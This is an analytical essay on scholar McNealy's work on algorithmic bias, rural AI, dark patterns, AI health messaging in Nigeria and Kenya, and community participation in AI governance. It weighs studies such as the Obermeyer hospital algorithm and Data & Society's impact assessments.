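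At the cutoff for automatic consideration, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But health providers spent roughly $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, the scores understated how sick Black patients were.

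To measure the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection, moving sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white patients until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. In models the researchers trained themselves, the highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7 percent Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which cut their measure of bias by 84 percent.

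Changing what the algorithm predicted did a great deal of good even though access to doctors was still unequal. This is a problem for McNealy's view that the surrounding system should come before the tool, because a hospital that waited for American medicine to become fair would have kept sick people out of the program for decades.

In other respects the study fits her argument closely. The algorithm turned an old inequality in spending into a new one in referrals, without anyone having to intend it. The researchers found the fault by asking where the cost figures came from, much the same question she puts to developers. Their repair also did not remove the original inequality. A Black patient with a corrected score could still live far from a clinic or have a doctor who took her symptoms less seriously. The manufacturer's willingness to help suggests carelessness rather than knowing neglect.

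### Farm data and cameras in rural housing

McNealy's work addresses exclusion by geography as well as race. McNealy (2023) argues in *We Need A Policy Agenda for Rural AI* that policymakers overlook the nearly 60 million Americans who live in rural areas, 14 million of whom identify as Black, Latino, Asian or Native American. Some of the harm that concerns her comes from being unable to use a technology at all. Supporters of telehealth present it as a remedy for rural hospital closures, but nearly 17 percent of rural residents lacked reliable broadband in 2019. A clinic that moves its appointments online may lose the patients who live farthest away.

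McNealy's less familiar example is precision agriculture, in which machines and sensors constantly collect data about crops and soil to raise yields and diagnose plant disease. Companies can combine these records to make inferences about farmers and their communities, so McNealy argues that the data do concern individuals, though many people would assume otherwise. Most of the systems are proprietary, and the provider's terms of service determine who owns the data and how well the company protects them.

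McNealy does not spell out what could be inferred from farm equipment data, but a lender could use one farm's planting dates, machine hours and yields to tell that the harvest is failing before the farmer asks for a loan. Yields from the surrounding farms might be enough to lower the lender's opinion of a neighbor who never bought the equipment. This extends her account of networked data from DNA to farm data. The harm is a reasonable prediction for now, because she identifies no farmer who lost a loan or paid a higher price this way. She wants a comprehensive federal data protection law to correct the imbalance of power.

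The evidence on public housing is better. McNealy writes that some rural housing authorities use facial recognition to watch residents, though she does not name any. The Washington Post had reported in May 2023 that cameras with facial recognition in Scott County, Virginia, scanned passers-by for people barred from public housing. Tenants who need subsidized housing cannot easily move to avoid the cameras.

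McNealy calls these tools "error-prone" but gives no error rates for rural housing. In *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya*, Bedoya discussed a retail case, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Rite Aid had run a face surveillance system for eight years and that the system disproportionately flagged women and people of color. Bedoya stressed that these were allegations in a settlement, so no court tested them. A housing authority's system that made similar mistakes could flag a tenant's visiting son.

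### Dark patterns and communities of color

An interface can also harm people without scoring them if it uses dark patterns, which are design choices that mislead or pressure people into decisions they did not intend. One example is a free trial that turns into a paid subscription with no obvious way to cancel. On April 29, 2021, McNealy spoke at an FTC workshop on a panel about the effects of dark patterns on communities of color. The FTC (2021) agenda lists her with Stephanie Nguyen, a research scientist, Mutale Nkonde, who ran AI for the People, and Kelly Quinn, a communication scholar.

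Nkonde gave the panel's clearest example. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Brings Dark Patterns to Light*, a law firm's account of the day, she described a ProPublica investigation of a tax preparation service that offered free filing to people with low incomes but hid the free option and steered them toward paid products. The service sorted customers by income, but Nkonde argued that income acted as a proxy for race, given the makeup of the American population. The panelists added that such designs make people lose time and privacy and feel embarrassed.

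McNealy's 2021 writing covers the general harms more fully than the racial ones. In *What Are Dark Patterns?*, McNealy (2021) describes countdown clocks on offers that never expire and an app that makes users turn off data collection in two separate places. She argues that organizations have too much power over the design for individuals to protect themselves, and asks policymakers to prohibit dark patterns.

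The article introduced *I, Obscura*, a collection of case studies that McNealy published with Nguyen. *I, Obscura* lists discrimination among the harms of dark patterns, including unfair treatment in jobs, housing and credit after a platform collects personal data. Discrimination is the only harm on the list that no case study illustrates. The cases concern popular products such as Tinder, Candy Crush and Instagram, and the discussion of them focuses on users in general.

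Other researchers had noticed the same gap. The Rita Allen Foundation published a report on a tip line that had collected examples of dark patterns from the public for about a month. It recommended that future work engage directly with underserved communities of color to learn how deceptive design affects their lives. Dunford (2022), in *Deceptive Design Untangled*, quoted McNealy as telling the Web Foundation, a group that campaigns for an open internet, that "Inequalities offline are amplified online". Her claim was plausible, but few people had measured it at the time.

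These harms may also be getting harder to measure. Frankfurt Kurnit reported a warning from the workshop that companies can use AI to adjust an interface for each person in real time. An investigator checking whether Black customers face more obstacles than white customers then has no single screen to examine.

Some critics doubt that design is to blame. In *The FTC's Efforts to Label Practices Dark Patterns* (2023), the technology policy think tank ITIF treats the FTC's campaign against dark patterns as an overreach. The FTC had presented a $3 million settlement with Credit Karma as a dark patterns case because the company tested which offers drew the most responses. ITIF replied that the illegal act was falsely telling customers they were "pre-approved", which the law already forbade. It made a similar point about a $100 million settlement with the phone company Vonage, which had allegedly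 charged people without their informed consent.

ITIF is right that ordinary deception law covered both cases, so a special ban seems less necessary. But Credit Karma learned from the tests which claims worked. Design can make an old kind of lie more profitable, and McNealy's concern about unequal power still applies even if regulators can act on it without a new statute.

### One set of numbers, two possible causes

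Records like Broward County's can establish a disparate impact if they include each person's group, the system's output and what happened afterward. Finding the cause is harder because different causes can produce the same records.

The worked example about reoffending shows why. It assumed that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in the other. Suppose instead that 50 people in each group commit a new crime, but police patrol the first group's neighborhood heavily and arrest all 50, while in the second they arrest only 20. The arrest records would be the same, and so would the tool's error rates, since researchers calculate them from arrests. Researchers therefore cannot use ProPublica's data, or Chouldechova's formula, which relies on the recorded rates, to determine whether the groups behaved differently or the police treated them differently.

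Separating the two requires evidence that the police did not produce, such as confidential surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed. Obermeyer and colleagues had comparable evidence in the hospital's medical records, which let them compare patients' costs with their blood pressure and diagnoses. Those records may miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so the true gap could have been wider than the one they found. Lower spending on Black patients also does not show how much of the difference came from distance, insurance, mistrust or individual doctors' decisions.

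The Broward and hospital studies also do not compare decisions made with the software to decisions made without it. They document unequal treatment by the tools but do not show that courts and hospitals treated people more equally before adopting the software.

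## Community participation in governing AI

McNealy's proposals would give affected people very different amounts of power. She advises developers to consider everyone a product could affect, starting with the first idea, and to drop a product that keeps harming a group after several redesigns. Both pieces of advice leave every decision with the developer, including whether the harm has continued, so a company could follow them without speaking to anyone outside it.

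In her January 2020 talk on the ecological approach, McNealy said that data governance must engage marginalized and vulnerable communities, and that companies and civil society groups must be "responsive to collective governance decisions". She wanted legislation to hold them accountable.

"Responsive" could mean that an organization must obey a community's decision or only that it must reply to it. If a town's residents vote against license plate readers, the first meaning would bar the police from installing them, while the second would let the police go ahead after publishing a letter explaining why. McNealy's call for legislation fits either meaning, since American agencies already have to answer public comments on many proposed rules and can then adopt the rules anyway. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for a "Right to AI", is more explicit in holding that every affected person and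 community is entitled to "shape, critique, and govern" AI infrastructure.

A collective decision also needs a body to make it. In 2020 McNealy was studying data trusts, in which trustees manage data for other people's benefit. She told the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications that organizations express their values through the data infrastructure they build, and that the dominant organizations' values have much to do with money and surveillance.

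### Rent parties and cryptoparties

Communities can also act without an invitation. In the talk *Cryptoparty as Rent Party*, McNealy (2019) compared the rent parties of the Harlem Renaissance, where tenants raised rent money through nights of jazz and celebration, with cryptoparties, where people teach one another to protect themselves from surveillance technology. Data & Society, which hosted the talk, says both kinds of party show communities filling gaps in infrastructure to support each other, which McNealy calls "community as technology".

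The comparison also suggests that self-help has limits. A rent party helped a tenant pay one month's rent but did not lower the rent. Similarly, a neighbor's doorbell camera can still record someone who has learned to encrypt her messages at a cryptoparty.

### The study of health messages in Nigeria and Kenya

*AI-Driven Health Messaging and Epistemic Justice in the Global South*, a 2025 study by McNealy and media and communications scholar Yewande Addie, examined what happens when health messages draw little on the people they address. Addie and McNealy compared 120 messages from Nigeria and Kenya about vaccine hesitancy and maternal health. Health ministries and local organizations produced 80 of them, and the other 40 came from ChatGPT and S.A.R.A.H., a prototype chatbot that the World Health Organization launched in April 2024 to answer basic health questions in eight languages.

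The authors used what they call comparative narrative analysis to examine how the messages reflected or excluded local knowledge, gendered perspectives and culturally grounded ways of telling a story. This coding depends on the researchers' judgment. Their abstract and public summaries include no counts for each fault and no measure of agreement between coders, so it is hard to tell how common any fault was.

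| Source | Strengths | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| S.A.R.A.H. | Medically precise | Templated and flat; often incomplete answers; sometimes needed a reset |
| ChatGPT | Livelier stories | Words or images that sometimes did not fit the culture |
| Ministries and local organizations | More accurate than the AI messages | Often reinforced the authority of Western medicine; made little use of community knowledge |

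To the researchers' surprise, the AI messages contained more cultural references than the traditional ones. *Vaccines and motherhood*, the research team's account for the vaccine alliance Gavi, describes a post for young Kenyans that addressed a fear about vaccines and fertility with the slogan "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!" But the references were often shallow. Some farming metaphors suited villagers but could alienate city readers. Some generated images had distorted faces, and S.A.R.A.H.'s avatar was a white woman.

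Nearly all the messages treated people as passive recipients of expert knowledge, regardless of who produced them. The organizations behind the traditional campaigns had money and a local presence, so working locally was evidently not enough to prevent this.

OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT, so the study is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT now garbles a language or distorts a face. But a newer model could still write a fluent message that gives its reader no decision to make.

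The researchers do not report testing the messages with Nigerian or Kenyan audiences, and the judgment that a message failed to resonate is their own. They recommend that health organizations test AI-generated content with the communities it is meant to serve.

The study also cannot show that co-design works, because it compares AI messages with traditional ones, not co-designed messages with messages written without the community. A proper test would vary participation and little else. For example, a health ministry could write one vaccine message alone and another with mothers from the district. Researchers would show each version to a random half of a new group of mothers, then record who understood it and who later brought a child to the clinic. The co-designed message might do better, or it might do no better than one a skilled local copywriter could write quickly.

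In the one result from real audiences that Gavi's article mentions, Igbo-language radio campaigns about malaria improved understanding among rural women in Nigeria. That is a good reason to translate messages, but a ministry can translate them without giving anyone a say in their content.

### Epistemic justice

In *Lessons from Nigeria and Kenya on Digital Colonialism in AI Health Messaging*, Addie and McNealy (2025) connect these faults to epistemic justice, which they describe as the question of whose knowledge institutions treat as legitimate and how cultural expertise enters a system. The philosopher Miranda Fricker brought the underlying idea to prominence in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, which describes, among other things, how prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credit than she deserves. If a nurse dismisses a pregnant woman's account of her symptoms because the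 woman is poor, the nurse wrongs her even if the treatment turns out to be right. A campaign's writers can wrong a whole district in a similar way if they never ask why people there distrust vaccines.

Respecting what people know doesn't require accepting everything they believe. Women in a district may be right about how the clinic treats them but wrong to believe that a vaccine will make them infertile. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI-Driven Health Messaging and Epistemic Justice in the Global South* (2025) quotes a policy essay's authors on the need for "balancing expert authority with cultural relevance". The essay does not explain who should decide when the two conflict.

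### Four proposals for governing health AI

Nigeria's 2024 AI strategy endorses human-centered design and cultural sensitivity, Kenya's 2025 draft stresses control over data, and the African Union's 2022 data framework warns of data colonialism. Addie and McNealy find little in any of them to turn these aims into practice. They propose that governments require:

- a period of community consultation before anyone deploys an AI health tool;
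- algorithmic impact assessments, which are reviews of a system's likely effects on people, that cover cultural fit as well as technical performance;
- local storage of data, to prevent outsiders from extracting health information without benefit to the community;
- proof of co-design from international funders and technology companies, with traditional health leaders and community representatives taking part in development as well as rollout.

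The message study gives the most support to the second proposal, since a review of cultural fit might catch a farming metaphor aimed at city readers. The study has no bearing on where a company keeps its data, and the argument for local storage relies on an analogy with mining. Niger revoked a French company's permit for a uranium mine, Botswana renegotiated its diamond agreements with De Beers, and Burkina Faso nationalized two gold mines. Addie and McNealy want countries to assert similar sovereignty over data, including "local ownership of data and models".

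This analogy is hard to reconcile with McNealy's 2020 argument that treating data like oil leaves out the people a record describes. Collective ownership avoids one of her objections to individual ownership, because a person could no longer sell a record that also exposes a cousin. But storing data on a server in Abuja gives a patient in Kano no say over her medical file, and it may make the file easier for her own government to obtain. She would still need the consultation and co-design proposed alongside local storage.

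### A rural agenda for AI

McNealy has made a similar case for rural communities in the United States. In her October 2023 article, which also covered farm data and facial recognition in public housing, she argued that they should help make AI policy, which takes more than "mere mentions in frameworks". She noted that Congress had provided $65 billion for broadband, but many places lacked data on who had a connection, so they might miss out on the money. A federal program to develop rural economies covered only 11 states and territories.

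McNealy relied partly on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in 2022. It recommended consulting "diverse communities" when building and auditing automated systems, and it counted rural areas among the underserved. The Blueprint was not binding, and by McNealy's own account, mentioning rural communities in a framework was not enough. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, and the Blueprint is now an archived document of the previous administration.

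A week after the article, McNealy held a workshop on rural AI in Gainesville, Florida. Hendrix attended, and in *What We're Talking About When We Talk About Rural AI* (2024) he lists connectivity, algorithmic discrimination and the link between AI and natural resources among the workshop's topics. The following May he interviewed McNealy and three other participants, from a Black technology program, a consultancy and New York University. The other three all work on technology or its social effects, and Hendrix doesn't say how many farmers or public housing tenants took part in the workshop.

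The Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellow, Tech Policy* describes McNealy's plan for her 2023 and 2024 fellowship there, which was to compare what residents and policymakers think about AI, first in the rural Southeast and later in Appalachia, the Midwest and other regions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Making Rural Communities Visible in Artificial Intelligence Through Rural Proofing in Kansas* cites evidence, including a 2025 review, that rural AI research is still underdeveloped and that models perform worse in rural settings.

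McNealy returned to the subject at meetings that the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation, held with 18 grantees and experts between April and September 2025. In the foundation's *Shaping AI on Rural Terms*, she asks whether a community that wants a technology also has "the infrastructure to sustain it". Without it, even a service that residents helped design would be of little use to them. She also asks how the AI ecosystem looks to rural residents, whose sense of who has influence often differs from an outsider's.

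At the meeting on storytelling, McNealy said that communities can define their own worth through the stories they tell. She gave the example of "Florida Cracker", which she described as a proud local term for someone scrappy, not an insult. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Rural Innovation Is Happening. Why Don’t We Hear More About It?*, she also calls data centers "a huge vector of exclusion and harm" and says that only a few of the promised jobs benefit local residents, though her quoted remarks include no job figures. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the human rights institute IHRB, describes communities in a growing number of countries mobilizing against large data centers.

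### Consultation without power

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organization invites people in but still ignores them. They count as participation the work people do for AI systems without pay or even without knowing it, such as labeling images to get past a website's security check. They distinguish consultation, which is short-term and usually involves a workshop or two, from participation as justice, which requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. They doubt that companies can easily sustain such a partnership, because a company makes money by selling the same product in many places, and each new place would need its own partnership.

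*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects. The vast majority consulted communities on narrow implementation details and gave them no real power to decide.

McNealy agrees with much of this criticism. She and Addie reject "superficial cultural adaptation" and want the law to require co-design. But a legal requirement can produce token participation. Sloane and colleagues note that when cities make workshops a condition of a building permit, the experts may hold the workshop and disregard what people tell them. Developers of health tools could likewise disregard what they hear in mandatory consultations unless the law also gives communities some power over the result, such as a right to delay a launch or appeal to a regulator.

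Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab has tried community-based assessments, including one in San José, California. The city had mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle to train software to detect potholes, illegal dumping, tents, and vehicles that people were living in. Residents told the lab they feared the city would use the system to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) report that after The Guardian put the story on its front page, the city shifted its focus from encampments and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had raised as a priority during the assessment. The news coverage seems to have forced the change, though the assessment helped shape what the city did instead.

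The lab's South African pilot assessed Zuzi, a chatbot based on GPT-4 that a nonprofit then called Kwanele was developing for survivors of gender-based violence. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) describes two two-hour workshops with 27 participants, who wrote scenarios about a fictional survivor named "T" and then tried the chatbot. They warned that an abuser might check a survivor's phone, and they found the advice to "talk to someone you trust" condescending to survivors who may have no such person. Some doubted that a chatbot suited the task at all.

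Kwanele mainly wanted feedback that would improve the model's performance. It committed to modest changes, such as more accurate definitions of abuse and consent, but made no formal changes during the assessment. Participants could ask whether Zuzi should exist, as McNealy would want, but only Kwanele could decide to drop it.

A third pilot, at a wellness company in San Francisco, raised concerns about people becoming dependent on chatbots. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* concludes from all three pilots that people need no technical expertise to foresee harm, and warns that without a commitment to act, assessments risk "sliding into symbolism". Data & Society's earlier progress report, *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, describes the researchers' worry that they might be rubber-stamping harmful systems, though some partners said the lab's presence had allowed them to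 slow down or refuse a project.

### Who speaks for a community, and how long it takes

The Zuzi workshops also show how hard it is to assemble a representative group. Six of the 27 participants were listed as survivors, while seven were AI researchers and students. The workshops were in English. The team consulted no rural survivors outside Kwanele's network and no children, although many of the scenarios involved children.

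Addie and McNealy also warn that digital platforms in Malawi, which gave educated, urban-based farmers better access to information, could leave poorer households at a disadvantage. Even a local consultation would miss the people with the most to lose if it reached only the connected farmers.

In the rural article, McNealy proposes involving more communities, which helps fill gaps but doesn't resolve disagreements. In San José, a homeowner who wants the parked vehicles gone is as much a resident as the family sleeping in one. McNealy's concern for people a product might harm suggests giving the family's objection more weight, but she offers no rule for doing so, and a simple vote could easily go against the family.

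Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) offers a more practical answer to the objection that participation is slow. Based on 18 months of pilots, it recommends two sessions of about 90 minutes with each community group. Organizers also need time for outreach, and money for interpreters, childcare and gift cards for participants. That is a small burden for a city about to adopt a system it may use for years, and the gift cards partly meet Sloane and colleagues' demand that organizations pay people for their work. A city would learn what residents fear, but the method does not measure a system's effects, so the city would need other evidence to find out how many people the system harmed. Young and Kneese consider some delay valuable because it gives staff time to reflect and build trust.

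Addie and McNealy's policy essay sets no length for the consultation period and makes no exception for outbreaks, when delay does more harm. If measles were spreading and a ministry had sound evidence that an AI tool would get more children vaccinated, waiting two months could lead to deaths. A law could let the ministry launch the tool immediately, on condition that it consult communities within a few weeks and withdraw the tool if they found a serious harm.
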